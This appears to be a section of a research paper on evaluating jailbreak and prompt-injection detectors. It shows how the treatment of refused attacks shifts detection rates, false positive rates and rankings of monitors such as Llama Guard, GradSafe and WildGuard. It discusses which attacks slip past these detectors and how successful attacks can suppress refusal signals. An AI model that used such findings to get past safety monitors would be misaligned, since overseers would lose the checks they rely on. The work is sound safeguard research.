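Let *n_S*, *n_R* and *n_B* be the numbers of successful, refused and benign prompts, and let *d_S*, *d_R* and *b* be the shares of each that the detector flags. When refused attempts count as attacks, the detector's flags on both groups go into the numerator and all attempts go into the denominator. With *s* as the share of attempts that succeed,

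$$\text{TPR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_S d_S + n_R d_R}{n_S+n_R} = s\,d_S + (1-s)\,d_R$$

Detector A flags 95% of successful attempts and 75% of refused ones. If 30% of attempts succeed, its detection rate over all attempts is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.81, which is 14 percentage points below its rate on successes alone. In general, the difference is (1 − *s*)(*d_S* − *d_R*), where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *d_S* and *d_R* are the detection rates on successful and refused attempts. The difference is small if nearly all attempts succeed or if the detector flags both groups about equally often.

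When refused attempts count as negatives, the false positive rate becomes a weighted average of the flag rates on benign prompts and refused attempts:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{n_B\,b + n_R\,d_R}{n_B+n_R}$$

The false positive rate now depends heavily on the size of the benign set. With 10,000 benign prompts instead of 1,000, detector A's rate would fall from 31.5 to 5.8 per cent, even though the detector would still flag 1 per cent of benign prompts and 75 per cent of refused attempts.

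AUROC changes in a similar way because it compares random pairs of prompts. Suppose that a successful attack outscores a benign prompt 99 per cent of the time but outscores a refused attempt only half the time. With 1,000 benign prompts and 700 refused attempts as negatives, AUROC would be

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.99 + 700 \times 0.50}{1{,}700} \approx 0.79$$

Without the refused attempts, it would be 0.99.

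Papers use both kinds of average, sometimes under names that don't make the difference clear. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applies ten types of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts and measures the share of the resulting 18,790 prompts that a detector stops. The denominator includes every generated prompt, whether or not a target model would have answered it.

*SkillHarm* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, defines a detector's false positive rate as how often it blocks runs in which no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the detector, this rate was 40 to 42 per cent. The paper calls these runs normal, but a run in which an attack failed may still contain malicious instructions, so the rate is a poor measure of how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work.

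### When the weaker detector ranks first

Detector B flags 180 of the same successful attacks, 686 of the refused attempts and 10 of the benign prompts.

| What the builder does with refused attempts | Detection rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Accuracy, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as attacks | 81.0%, **86.6%** | 1.0%, 1.0% | 90.0%, **92.8%** |
| Removes them | **95.0%**, 60.0% | 1.0%, 1.0% | **98.1%**, 90.0% |
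| Counts them as negatives | **95.0%**, 60.0% | **31.5%**, 40.9% | **72.5%**, 59.2% |

Over all attempts, B has a higher detection rate than A and the same false positive rate, but it misses 120 successful attacks, compared with 15 for A. B's advantage comes entirely from detecting attempts that the target model refused on its own. An operator looking for repeat attackers could still prefer B, but A is better for preventing harmful answers.

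The ranking depends on how many attempts succeed. B leads over all attempts when *s* is below

$$s^* = \frac{d_R^B-d_R^A}{(d_S^A-d_S^B)+(d_R^B-d_R^A)} = \frac{0.23}{0.35+0.23} \approx 0.40$$

If only 10 per cent of attempts succeeded and the flag rates within each group stayed the same, A's detection rate would be 77.0 per cent and B's 94.2 per cent. A benchmark that counts every attempt as an attack can therefore favour detectors like B more strongly as target models get better at refusing.

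A reader who knows only the overall detection rate *D* and the success share can still put limits on the detection rate for successes:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{D-(1-s)}{s}\right) \le d_S \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

The lower limit assumes that the detector flags every refused attempt, and the upper limit assumes that it flags as few of them as its overall detection rate allows. For B's overall rate of 86.6 per cent, the limits are 55.3 and 100 per cent. At the 3.4 per cent success rate in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, a detector could flag 95 per cent of all attempts and still miss every successful one.

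Judge errors narrow the measured gap between A and B again. If a third of the attempts labelled successful had really been refused, B's measured detection rate on successes would rise from 60.0 to 72.7 per cent, while A's would fall from 95.0 to 88.3 per cent.

### Attacks that pass both the detector and the model

For Wang and colleagues, a successful attack must get past both the detector and the target model. The share of attempts that do so is

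$$\text{joint success} = s\,(1-d_S)$$

The joint success rate is 1.5 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B. Multiplying the success share by the overall miss rate, as Zhang and colleagues do, would give 5.7 per cent for A and 4.0 per cent for B, which wrongly makes B look better than A.

Rearranging the formula gives *d_S* = 1 − joint success / *s*. Wang and colleagues report each attack's success rate with and without a detector, and how many attempts the detector let through. A reader can use these figures to calculate separate detection rates for successful and failed attempts.

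This works only if the prompts stay the same with and without the detector, but some of the attacks search for new prompts on each run. One of these succeeded 13 per cent of the time against the unprotected Llama-3-8B and 14 per cent of the time behind a filter that let every prompt through, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

A set of 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts from online forums does allow the calculation. Of these, 78 succeeded against Llama-3. The table includes Gradient Cuff, a detector that measures how much changes to the prompt affect the model's tendency to refuse. The figures for Llama Guard, SelfDefend and WildGuard are for versions that read only the prompt.

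| Detector | Flagged, all 1,000 attempts | Flagged, 78 successes | Flagged, 922 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 40.1% | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.7% | 20.5% | 45.7% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 73.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Gradient Cuff | 94.2% | 79.5% | 95.4% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 94.9% | 96.9% |

GradSafe flagged 401 attempts but stopped only one that would have succeeded. Llama Guard's overall rate was 3.6 points higher, but it stopped 16 attempts that would have succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave the response the highest score on a five-point scale, so the failed attempts include some that drew empty compliance or partly harmful answers, as well as those the model refused.

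The rankings did reverse for an attack that splits a request into parts. GradSafe flagged 58 of 100 attempts and stopped none of the 10 that succeeded, while SelfDefend flagged 41 and stopped 3. But with only 10 successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

### Detectors that depend on refusal

A detector that reads the target model's refusal signal could plausibly show Detector B's pattern, since a successful attack may have suppressed that signal. But researchers need to test this for each detector, because Chua and colleagues found that some successful attacks leave the signal active, and *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that an earlier signal often persists when an attack suppresses the final one.

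GradSafe and Gradient Cuff both use the target model's internal signals, and both flagged failed attacks more often than successful ones, which fits the hypothesis. But Llama Guard, which uses only the text, also had a large gap. It may flag many of the same openly harmful prompts that Llama-3 refuses.

Wang and colleagues also ran the 1,000 forum prompts on Vicuna-13B, which refuses less often. GradSafe's overall flag rate fell from 40.1 to 0.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this kind of decline to GradSafe's reliance on the target model's safety training. However, GradSafe also missed nearly all of the 526 attempts that failed on Vicuna, so the decline may come from a signal that is weak on Vicuna in general, not just from successful attacks suppressing it.

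The choice of target model can change a detector's results on a success-only benchmark. Llama Guard flagged 43.7 per cent of all prompts with either Vicuna or Llama-3 as the target, as expected, since it doesn't use the target model. But it flagged 59.1 per cent of the 474 prompts that succeeded against Vicuna, compared with 20.5 per cent of those that succeeded against Llama-3. A benchmark builder could therefore almost triple Llama Guard's reported detection rate by changing only the target model.

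### Comparing detectors on different denominators

Researchers often test response detectors only on harmful responses, which makes the results hard to compare with those of prompt detectors tested on all attempts.

Wang and colleagues put both kinds of measurement in one column, the "pass guardrail rate". On the forum prompts with Llama-3 as the target, this rate was 3.3 per cent for the version of WildGuard that reads prompts and 2.0 per cent for the version that reads responses. The prompt version did better, however, when they counted attacks that got through both the detector and the model, with a joint success rate of 0.4 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the response version.

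Three detectors in the study have response versions, and for each of these versions the pass rate equals the joint success rate on every attack. A prompt detector's pass rate also includes attempts that the model then refuses. The pass rate makes up a fifth of Wang and colleagues' overall score, so this difference affects their ranking.

Piet and colleagues report both rates for the active monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime*. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 95.9 per cent of the attacks that drew harmful outputs and 81.5 per cent of all attempts. The monitor discards prompts with harmless outputs, so *d_R* is zero by design, which accounts for the whole gap between the two rates. The paper's introduction gives 4.1 per cent as the monitor's true positive rate, but its table lists that figure as the false negative rate, which agrees with the 95.9 per cent detection rate.

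The same table compares the monitor with three prompt detectors at a 1 per cent false positive rate. One is the continuous detector, which Piet and colleagues retrain each week on its own labels.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Attacks in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous detector | 0.2% | All attempts |
| The same detector without retraining | 2.0% | All attempts |
| Active monitor | 4.1% | Those with harmful outputs |
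| PromptGuard | 13.1% | All attempts |

The active monitor missed 18.5 per cent of all attempts, which would rank it below PromptGuard. But either detector could be better at stopping the attacks that drew harmful outputs. These made up about 85 per cent of attempts, so the limits above imply that PromptGuard missed between 0 and 15.4 per cent of them.

Piet and colleagues also tried the continuous detector with different underlying models. The last column applies the same limits to the weekly retrained versions.

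| Model used for the detector | Detection without retraining | Detection with weekly retraining | Possible detection on attacks with harmful outputs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fully fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8–100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with only a final classifier trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.8–100% |
| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 93.6–100% |

These ranges are narrow because most of the attacks worked. Even so, TinyLlama and the active monitor could switch order if only attacks that produced harmful outputs are counted. TinyLlama's overall rate is 13 points above the monitor's 81.5 per cent, but its range on those attacks includes the monitor's 95.9 per cent.

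Piet and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of the attacks missed by the fully fine-tuned detector had not produced a harmful response. Combined with the overall miss rate of 0.2 per cent, this implies that the detector missed about 0.13 per cent of attacks that produced harmful responses and 0.6 per cent of the rest. It probably missed only seven or eight of the benchmark's roughly 3,900 attacks, so one or two more misses could change these figures considerably.

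Attacks that were not in the benchmark were much harder to detect. Piet and colleagues combined each of 32 evolved attack texts and 24 optimised suffixes with 50 harmful requests, making 1,600 and 1,200 prompts respectively.

| | Evolved prompts | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with harmful outputs | 77% | 74% |
| Active monitor, attacks with harmful outputs | 51% | 79% |
| Active monitor, all attempts | 40% | 59% |
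| Continuous detector, attacks with harmful outputs | 10% | 14% |
| Continuous detector, all attempts | 9% | 12% |

The active monitor has the higher rate whether or not failed attempts are counted, so their treatment does not affect the ranking here. Counting them lowers the monitor's rate by 11 and 20 points, but the continuous detector's by only 1 and 2. Judging by the rounded figures, the continuous detector flagged about 6 per cent of attempts with harmless outputs, fairly close to its low rate on the other attempts.

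### Matching flags to individual outcomes

Researchers can avoid working backwards from averages by recording, for each prompt, both whether a detector flagged it and whether the attack succeeded. Qian and colleagues did this by replaying stored attack prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat and matching detector decisions to records of each attack's outcome. Of the 29,200 positions in their replay, 1,729 (5.9 per cent) held a successful attack.

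| Detector | Successful attacks flagged | Successful attacks missed | Joint success over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 682 (39.4%) | 1,047 | 3.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 501 (29.0%) | 1,228 | 4.2% |

The joint rates look low mainly because Llama-2 stopped 94 per cent of the attempts by itself. The detectors still missed most of the attacks that worked. Qian and colleagues assume that a flag always prevents the harmful response, so the actual joint rates could be higher.

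They also added a monitor that looks for unfamiliar types of attack in a series of prompts. Once it raises an alarm, the system flags every later prompt in that series. With MTK, one version of the monitor flagged 2,240 more prompts, and 163 of these were successful attacks.

| What the builder does with unsuccessful attempts | How the 2,240 extra flags count |
|---|---|
| Counts them as attacks | 2,240 correct detections |
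| Removes them | 163 correct detections |
| Counts them as negatives | 163 correct detections and 2,077 false positives |

The monitor could seem to have made no mistakes or to have been wrong 93 per cent of the time, depending on how refused attempts are counted. Qian and colleagues point out that adding any source of flags can only increase the number of successful attacks stopped, so stopping 163 of them does not establish that this monitor is better than another with the same number of alarms.

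The same stored prompt can appear in many series, and the researchers did not keep a count of the distinct prompts behind the 1,729 successes. The percentages are therefore less precise than the large totals suggest. The replay also contains no benign traffic, so it cannot provide a false positive rate for ordinary users.

### What to publish

The following table gives the counts needed to apply any of the three labelling rules to detectors A and B, with the 1,000 benign prompts divided into ordinary and boundary prompts. The last three columns give each group's role under each rule.

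| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Attempt labelling | Success-only labelling | Outcome labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 300 | 285 | 180 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Refused attempt | 700 | 525 | 686 | Attack | Leave out | Negative |
| Empty compliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | Attack | Leave out | Negative |
| Attempt without a verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | Attack | Leave out | Leave out |
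| Ordinary benign | 900 | 4 | 8 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Boundary benign | 100 | 6 | 2 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The detection rate is the number of flags in the "Attack" rows divided by the number of prompts in those rows. The false positive rate is the same ratio for the "Negative" rows. Separate reporting gives a rate for each row. A benchmark that includes direct harmful requests needs another row for them.

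Attempts without a verdict need their own row because a judge may refuse to assess a harmful response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge declined to score 240 responses, none of which was a refusal by the target model. One type of attack accounted for 197 of them, and 152 of those 197 were successful. Counting the judge's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate against each defence by 7 to 9 percentage points.

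A reader who wants to apply a fixed false positive budget under another labelling rule needs more than the counts at one threshold. If refused attempts are negatives, a 1 per cent budget allows 17 flags on the 1,700 negatives, but detector A currently produces 535. The threshold would have to rise, and the counts don't show how many successful attacks A would still catch. The builder should also publish each prompt's detector score, its group and the number of responses judged successful. If the attack text is too dangerous to release, an anonymous identifier can replace it.

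The counts also depend on how the builder obtained the outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Mu recommends testing judges on more than one set of attacks and assessing them by the kinds of errors they make, because overall accuracy can hide errors that inflate success rates. The following entries would let readers interpret or repeat the classification.

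| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target model | Exact version, system instructions and any other safeguards in use |
| Samples | Number of responses per attempt, temperature and maximum response length |
| Success rule | How many responses must succeed for the attempt to count as successful |
| Judge | Exact version, scoring instructions, cut-off and treatment of missing verdicts |
| Judge errors | False positives and false negatives on a human-labelled sample, by attack type |
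| Detector | Exact version, threshold and prompts used to set it |
| Attempt selection | Source of the attempts, and any that the builder or attack program discarded |
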